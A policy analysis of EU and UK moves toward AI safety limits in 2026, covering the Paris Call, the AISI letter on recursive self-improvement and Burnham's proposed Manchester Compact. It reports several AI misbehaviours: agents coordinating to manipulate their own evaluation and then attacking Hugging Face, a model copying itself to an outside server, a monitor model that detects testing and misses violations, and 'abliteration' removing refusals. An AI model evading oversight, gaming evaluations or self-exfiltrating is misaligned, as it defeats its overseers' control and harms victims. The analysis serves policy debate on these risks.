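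In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country. The EU has the AI Act and its Code of Practice. Strict compliance could require very little of a developer in the UK, which has no law designed for frontier models.

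Under this heading, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support evaluation by outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which is weaker than the mandatory testing the Call for Control demands. They acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but did not promise to withhold the weights of models vulnerable to it.

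Their most interesting promise is to install fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This resembles the Global Call's example of a ban on systems that nobody can shut down, but it covers only operations the developer controls. If the self-copying model had reached someone else's server, the company could keep its promise by switching off the original, even if the copy kept running.

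The Paris text goes further than most of what the EU had agreed before because it covers training and internal use. It is unclear how far the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Paris text clearly includes them, but nobody can enforce it.

Governments recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. In 2025, the EU had abandoned its proposed AI liability law.

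In the third commitment, on warnings, the signatories want rapid alert systems and closer agreement on how to classify incidents. They also see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may be coming. This wording suits the near miss in the self-copying example better than a definition based on actual harm would. Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, such as a lab employee who has reasonable grounds to fear a systemic risk and would otherwise risk dismissal by speaking up. They agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

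The Paris Call is arguably weaker on prohibitions than the commitments companies made in Seoul. The companies promised to stop developing a model in the extreme case where no safeguard was good enough, and the Paris Call does not repeat that promise. It mentions pauses and restrictions only as examples of what a fail-safe mechanism might do, and it does not specify when a developer would have to use one.

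### Dublin, the ethics advisers and the ministers' pact

Four days after the Paris Call, Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has become one of the field's best-known critics, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, joined EU leaders at a summit in Dublin. The leaders discussed how Europe could build its AI industry while making sure that companies develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026).

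The choice of guests reflects the EU's difficulty fairly well, since leaders who want a European champion at the frontier have a reason to avoid limits that would apply to it too. Mistral had just signed the Paris Call, but in 2025 Mensch had joined the chief executives who wanted a two-year pause in the AI Act.

On 16 November the Commission's advisers on science and ethics published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism. They argued that traditional guardrails are no longer enough and that safety and security must be "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI.

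Taken literally, an absolute prerequisite is a red line, since no benefit could justify going ahead without it. The advisers' recommendations are more flexible. Low-risk uses could advance faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. The advisers also asked for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", which implies weighing harm against benefit.

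Reversibility is a useful addition to the debate because it separates dangers that regulators can correct from those they can't. A bank can quickly withdraw a faulty chatbot, but nobody can recall published weights or be sure of finding every copy of a model that has spread by itself. The case for a prohibition is strongest where an order to withdraw the model would come too late. The advisers asked for more caution in these cases but did not recommend a ban in the summary of their statement.

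They were firmer about existing law and warned against compromising it. They wanted the EU to stay vigilant despite "external pressures". They also wanted Europe to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop them, and to learn from near misses as well as failures.

On 1 December Politico reported that EU ministers were calling for a global agreement on AI safety. The Belarusian news site Charter 97 summarised the report in *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026). Ministers and officials from several countries had responded to new warnings from Amodei, but they emphasised different things:

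- Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, wanted the EU to agree on a single position and initiate an international agreement. In October Hungary had proposed letting independent experts assess the work of frontier labs.
- Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, wanted Europe to take a more active part in writing international rules.
- Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia said that threats such as AI propaganda and autonomous weapons needed a global approach.
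- Dariusz Standerski of Poland thought that legislation was not enough and asked for investment and automated defences against cyber-attack.

Henna Virkkunen, speaking for the Commission, talked about stronger cybersecurity and closer coordination between governments and business. She and Standerski may have concentrated on cybersecurity because Anthropic had recently disclosed theoretical weaknesses in encryption.

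Hungary's support is useful because it had signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. But in their reported remarks, the ministers said little about what a pact would contain. Pakosta's two examples concern what people do with AI, while Tanács's October proposal was about access for evaluators.

Amodei was more specific than any of them. On the same day he proposed five measures, including compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and restrictions on using AI to create more advanced AI. He also wanted a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company finishes training a new frontier model, so that it could check the model's safety. By December, the head of an American AI company was publicly asking for firmer limits than most European ministers were.

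### How much leverage the EU has

The EU's main leverage is its market, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order models off it. Within days of Amodei's essay, the EU told AI companies that they must prove they comply with its safety rules to operate in Europe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. In October, incidents at AI labs gave the Commission its first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

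The British government has no comparable powers over frontier models. Yet AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos before its deployment, while the Commission was still waiting for access in May. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model after waiting about three months, according to Euronews (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 10 September 2026).

The new enforcement powers had begun five weeks earlier and may have helped. But the delay shows a weakness in relying on a power to withdraw models. The Commission has to show that a model is dangerous, which it can hardly do without testing it. If testing starts three months late and an investigation takes several more, the developer may have replaced the model before the case ends.

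European dependence on foreign models is another weakness. When Anthropic halted access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, Euronews used the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline for *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It concentrates on securing access to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

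If European hospitals, banks and cyber-defenders rely on a model, ordering its withdrawal would hurt them as well as the developer. A developer that knows this may doubt that the Commission would go through with it. Access does not always weaken control, since a company that wants European customers has a reason to cooperate with European regulators. But the EU has more bargaining power when European companies can replace the model.

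The market also gives the EU little leverage over AI self-improvement, the danger von der Leyen emphasised most. A lab may sell nothing in Europe while it uses an unreleased model to design the next one. The Commission could refuse the finished product, but by then the self-improvement she wanted to slow would already have happened. To address this risk, the EU needs the US government or the companies to cooperate, so von der Leyen's invitation to the labs makes sense even though it looks deferential.

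### Has the EU moved towards capability limits?

The EU's focus has shifted since July. In Geneva that month, the Commission's Roberto Viola asked for information-sharing and preparation. Two months later, von der Leyen talked about slowing development and endorsed compulsory tests, capability thresholds and human control. Article 5 of the AI Act covers none of these subjects.

The EU's policy has changed less. Neither a duty to test nor a threshold that triggers a meeting prohibits the release of any model. The AI Act already requires testing, and the Commission already had the power to withdraw a model. The autumn's additions were mostly international. The EU now wants other governments to share some of its duties, and it supports the idea of an institution that could one day host talks about limits.

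It is also hard to say that the EU as a whole has taken even this position. Von der Leyen and eight member states signed one text, three member states signed the other, and only Finland and the Netherlands signed both. Tanács's request for a single EU position suggests that the EU still had none in December.

The strongest argument that a bigger change is under way is that common tests and an institution with thresholds would prepare for a later ban, since capability limits usually need both first. Governments cannot forbid an ability they cannot measure, and they have no forum in which to agree on a maximum. The history since Bletchley gives some reason for doubt, because governments have been promising this groundwork since 2023. The Seoul ministers wanted proposals for thresholds by February 2025, and 19 months later the Call for Control was still asking for an institution with thresholds.

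The EU could also address self-improvement through a use ban, the kind of rule it knows best. Amodei's proposed restriction on using AI to build more advanced AI is, in form, such a ban, aimed at developers. Article 5 could in principle include one, such as a prohibition on letting a model train its successor without human approval at each stage. Legislators would have to distinguish this from the routine use of AI to write and speed up software, which researchers have found hard to do. The ban would also not bind a laboratory in California.

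A capability limit for models sold in Europe would be easier to write. The Code of Practice already requires each signatory to decide what level of risk it considers unacceptable. The Commission could press for a common minimum, under which no signatory would release a model that had copied itself to an outside server without authorisation during testing. This would not require a treaty or American consent, although a developer could refuse to sign the Code. The Commission's list of initiatives from the State of the Union speech does not include such a limit.

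## The UK's proposal for a Manchester Compact, September–December 2026

AI was not a priority for Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026. He has admitted that he needed persuading to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. By the end of November he had made control of AI the main goal of the UK's year in charge of the G20, whose members include the EU. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. The compact's core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

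### Burnham's offer at the UN

In September, politicians were asking whether the UK could still access the most capable models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about a *Financial Times* story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years.

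Later that month Burnham flew to New York for the UN General Assembly and offered to broker a worldwide agreement through the G20. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because it had good relations with the EU, the US and China, and expertise from AISI. He said that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, but that he did not want to become a "doom-monger". He was about to meet Donald Trump for the first time as prime minister and planned to assure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

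In a speech to the General Assembly on the evening of 22 September, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency and to work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He said these would give governments the "transparency and access" they needed to prepare for the risks and make sure AI development was safe. In the passages B.T. quotes, he asked for information about AI but did not call for limits on it.

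Burnham did not sign the Call for Control, which came out that same week. Stanciuc's report on the text gives no British reason. The UK may have hoped to act as a broker and so avoided a text that Washington and Beijing had both stayed out of, but seven weeks later it signed the Paris Call, which neither of them had signed.

The Call's request for a new international institution may have been a bigger obstacle. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* on 1 September that the White House would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The Paris Call went no further than exploring a cooperation mechanism. This explanation fits the UK's choices better, though ministers have not confirmed it.

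The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. The UK has a permanent seat on the council and chaired its first debate on the subject in July 2023, but Burnham built his plan around the G20. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the US, China and Russia can each veto its resolutions. G20 leaders also work by consensus, but their promises are easier to agree on because they are political and not legally binding.

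### The argument over a British law

The government was less clear about what it wanted at home. At the Labour Party conference in late September, Burnham promised a "new global code" for AI, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued against a domestic bill.

Narayan did not think the UK's existing approach was enough. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risks had only grown and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He wanted countries to strengthen their defences. He worried most about cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that go beyond their instructions. He doubted that these threatened human existence, because the "logical loops" required were "quite significant and severe".

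He also claimed that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his two reasons: Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese's co-publisher Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law.

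He said that a developer may lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that uses unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. It may be able to avoid this risk by training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes image generators, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

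Copyright would be a strange basis for a red line because it depends on who owns the training data, not on what the model can do. A harmless chatbot trained on pirated novels would infringe copyright, but a model that escaped its developer's control would not if the developer had licensed all the training data.

Two parliamentary committees wanted the government to go further. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules. Two concern the government's lack of powers over access to models and their release. The MPs also found that the government has not defined which risks are acceptable, that developers have no general duty to report incidents, and that there are too few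 controls on how companies use models internally before release. They wanted new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, and began collecting evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention in 2027.

The public probably agreed with the MPs. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* cites polls showing up to 89% support for AI regulation.

In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before any AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He gave no timetable for a bill.

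There is a reasonable case for this order. Most leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which a British law would struggle to control, and companies would rather follow one set of rules than several. But Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law would have some use. Burnham is also asking other governments to accept a principle that he could not enforce at home.

### What AISI told the Prime Minister

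The AI Security Institute's directors warned Burnham about recursive self-improvement in a four-page letter dated 29 November, which the government published the next day. The institute's *Technical primer*, released alongside it, explains the term. AI companies already use AI agents to write code, run experiments and repair research software. As AI improves, it can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which the whole process no longer needs human intervention.

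In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They did not tell Burnham that AI had reached that point. The same trend could speed up development and weaken monitoring, leaving less time to find problems as they became harder to see.

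Much of their evidence on speed came from the companies. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, and ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, report the main figures:

- AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.
- For each day an OpenAI researcher worked, AI agents under that person's direction did almost six eight-hour days of work. At the start of the year they did half a day.
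- OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.
- METR, the model-testing organisation, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Hours of agent work and spending on agents show how much the labs use AI, but an agent can work for a week on an experiment that teaches the lab nothing. METR's estimate is more useful because it concerns the models' progress. Even a doubling is well short of full automation, and AISI's primer notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The rise at Anthropic is still remarkable for six months, and it is the best reason to doubt that governments can wait until the trend is certain.

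The evidence on oversight is more worrying. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Automatic monitors flagged around 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of them. Anthropic's staff could in principle step in at any time, but they would rarely know when they needed to.

AISI also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could supervise another model. It missed 19% of the known safety violations, and 51% when AISI also showed it the other model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The written reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, though the figures alone cannot confirm this. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of test runs, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

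The letter also described the July attack on Hugging Face in more detail than OpenAI's first confirmation had. According to ai-monitor, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. The passages Faisal quotes describe the problem and do not call for a ban or a pause. AISI's practical suggestions are in the primer, which discusses what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public follow the trend. AISI's proposals for international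 standards were to come later.

### The announcement of 30 November

Burnham presented his plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the official version. Burnham wanted nations to "rally behind a core principle: humans must always retain control over AI systems", and to agree urgently on four guardrails:

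- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good:** the public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

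AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other governments, and to companies that wanted independent evaluations. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, to pursue the opportunities of AI and manage its risks.

The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber-defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That came on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. The announcement does not divide the money between these purposes, so the increase for testing frontier models could be much smaller than £500 million.

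A cyber-attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham told the MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The attack made the subject urgent, but it is a poor example of the danger his core principle addresses, because if criminals directed the AI, humans were in control of it throughout.

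The government's immediate legal response was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report such an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not. Burnham conceded that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

### What a developer would have to stop doing

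The core principle sounds like a red line, but nobody can obey or break it until governments define "control", and the four guardrails only partly define it. The similar sentence in the Call for Control has the same problem.

| Guardrail | Kind of limit | What a developer would have to stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An aim; a capability limit if governments define control strictly | Nothing specific yet |
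| Transparency | A duty to report | Keeping known risks and incidents secret |
| Independent checks | A duty to test | Refusing access to outside evaluators |
| AI for good | An aim, with a hint of a use ban | Nothing specific yet |

None of the guardrails is a ban as it stands, and none sets a capability threshold. AISI's standards could add thresholds.

The control guardrail has a more basic difficulty. If no known method can ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, no current frontier model fully meets the requirement that AI "does what we want". Enforcing this strictly would take them all off the market, which Burnham plainly does not intend, since he wants AI to transform healthcare and drive growth. Governments would therefore have to decide how often and how seriously a model may depart from what its developers intend. Once they weigh those failures against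 the model's usefulness, they are managing a risk rather than enforcing a red line.

The requirement that people can "step in" is easier to turn into a rule. Governments could forbid developers to run any system that their staff cannot shut down within a set time, and inspectors could test this with a drill. The companies that signed the Paris Call have already promised shutdown mechanisms. But these mechanisms help only if staff know when to use them, and OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until the victim told it.

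The definition matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement, the danger that prompted the proposal. Suppose a lab's agents design a new training method over a weekend, run the experiments and begin training the lab's next model. On Monday a researcher reads a one-page summary and approves the rest of the run. The lab can say that a human made the decision, but if the researcher could not have understood the method or spotted a flaw in it, the approval changed nothing.

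Burnham told MPs that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, but the announcement does not list any decisions that a developer may never leave to AI. To make human control a red line, governments could write such a list, which might include starting to train a more capable model or changing the software that monitors the agents. They could also set a minimum standard for human review, so that a signature on a summary would not count. The lab in the example would then have to stop its agents before training began.

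Transparency would change companies' behaviour more predictably. A developer would have to tell governments about an escaped agent even if the news hurt its share price. But like the off switch, this duty would work only if the company noticed the escape.

Independent checks would mean that every developer was expected to accept AISI's arrangements, which are now voluntary. This would help with September's access problems unless the developer's own government objected. But the guardrail, like those arrangements, has no rule for what happens when a model fails. If models usually suspect that they are being tested, the tests are also becoming less informative.

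The fourth guardrail, AI for good, is the vaguest, but one part of it could be the strictest of all if governments applied it literally to models that can help to make biological weapons. Nobody could then publish the weights of such a model, because a developer cannot control who obtains published weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, so it would be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept a strict version.

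### Why the G20 might work

The UK last chaired the G20 in 2009, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. Burnham hopes to repeat this with AI, Enikos reports. At their London summit that April, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board. It cannot make binding law, but it coordinates national regulators and monitors whether they carry out what they agreed. AISI's standards could work similarly, with governments agreeing on a common text and each enforcing it at home.

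The G20 also has the right members, including all the large AI powers that did not sign the Call for Control. The UK can offer them AISI's three years of experience testing frontier models. ABC News puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

The comparison with 2009 is limited because Brown's counterparts had just watched their banks fail, and each had banks to regulate. Burnham is asking governments to act before a disaster, and only a few of them host a frontier developer. Chatham House (2026), the foreign policy institute, argued in March that competition over AI makes coordination "close to impossible". It advised preparing for a crisis and planning how to use the aftermath to reach an agreement. If that is right, the Compact may be most useful as a draft for governments to use after a crisis.

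Time is another problem. The Manchester summit is a year away, and the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Burnham accepted that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the summit. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his timeline could shift dramatically.

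### The US, China and the labs

In a December Chatham House commentary, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the UK can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the US and China to join. This is hard to dispute, because nearly all the companies that might achieve recursive self-improvement are in those two countries. An agreement without them could improve testing and reporting elsewhere, but would not stop a lab in California or Hangzhou from automating its research.

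The US position in the autumn was discouraging. The White House had asked G20 members for a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Trump argued that slowing American labs would give China an advantage. In September, two months before Burnham announced the guardrails, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The Compact leaves the United States some room to join. Burnham has asked for principles and standards, not the new oversight body that the White House opposes. Trump's main argument would also be much weaker against a limit that bound China too. But the United States and China each have a reason to wait for the other, and neither would trust a promise it could not check. American inspectors would find it very difficult to confirm that people still directed the research at a Chinese lab, and Chinese inspectors would have equal difficulty at an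 American one.

Competition between American and Chinese alliances makes a joint text harder to agree. In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) describes a leaked August memo in which the US warned dozens of countries that joining Beijing's framework would exclude them from the US-led coalition. A compact signed by both powers would not force other countries to choose, but if China signed without the US, Washington might see it as another rival framework.

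The alternative is a "coalition of the willing", the phrase in Enikos' headline. Governments that agreed could adopt AISI's standards and refuse to buy from developers that ignored them. That would put some commercial pressure on the labs but, like the EU's market power, would hardly affect models used only internally.

Burnham began by consulting AI companies. Two days before the announcement, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI soon afterwards. The Prime Minister's Office announced no commitments from any of them and mentioned no talks with Chinese developers.

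The limits on automated research that Amodei proposed on 1 December are firmer than anything in the four guardrails, so Burnham could probably ask for a good deal more without losing Anthropic's support. It is less certain that other labs would accept the same limits, especially any that are behind and hope automated research will help them catch up.

The Miami summit will be an early test, because the US is the host and the UK wants AISI's standards discussed there. Burnham takes over the presidency later in December. Enikos describes agreement on those technical standards as his first task, and reports that divisions within his government and the tight schedule are making it harder.
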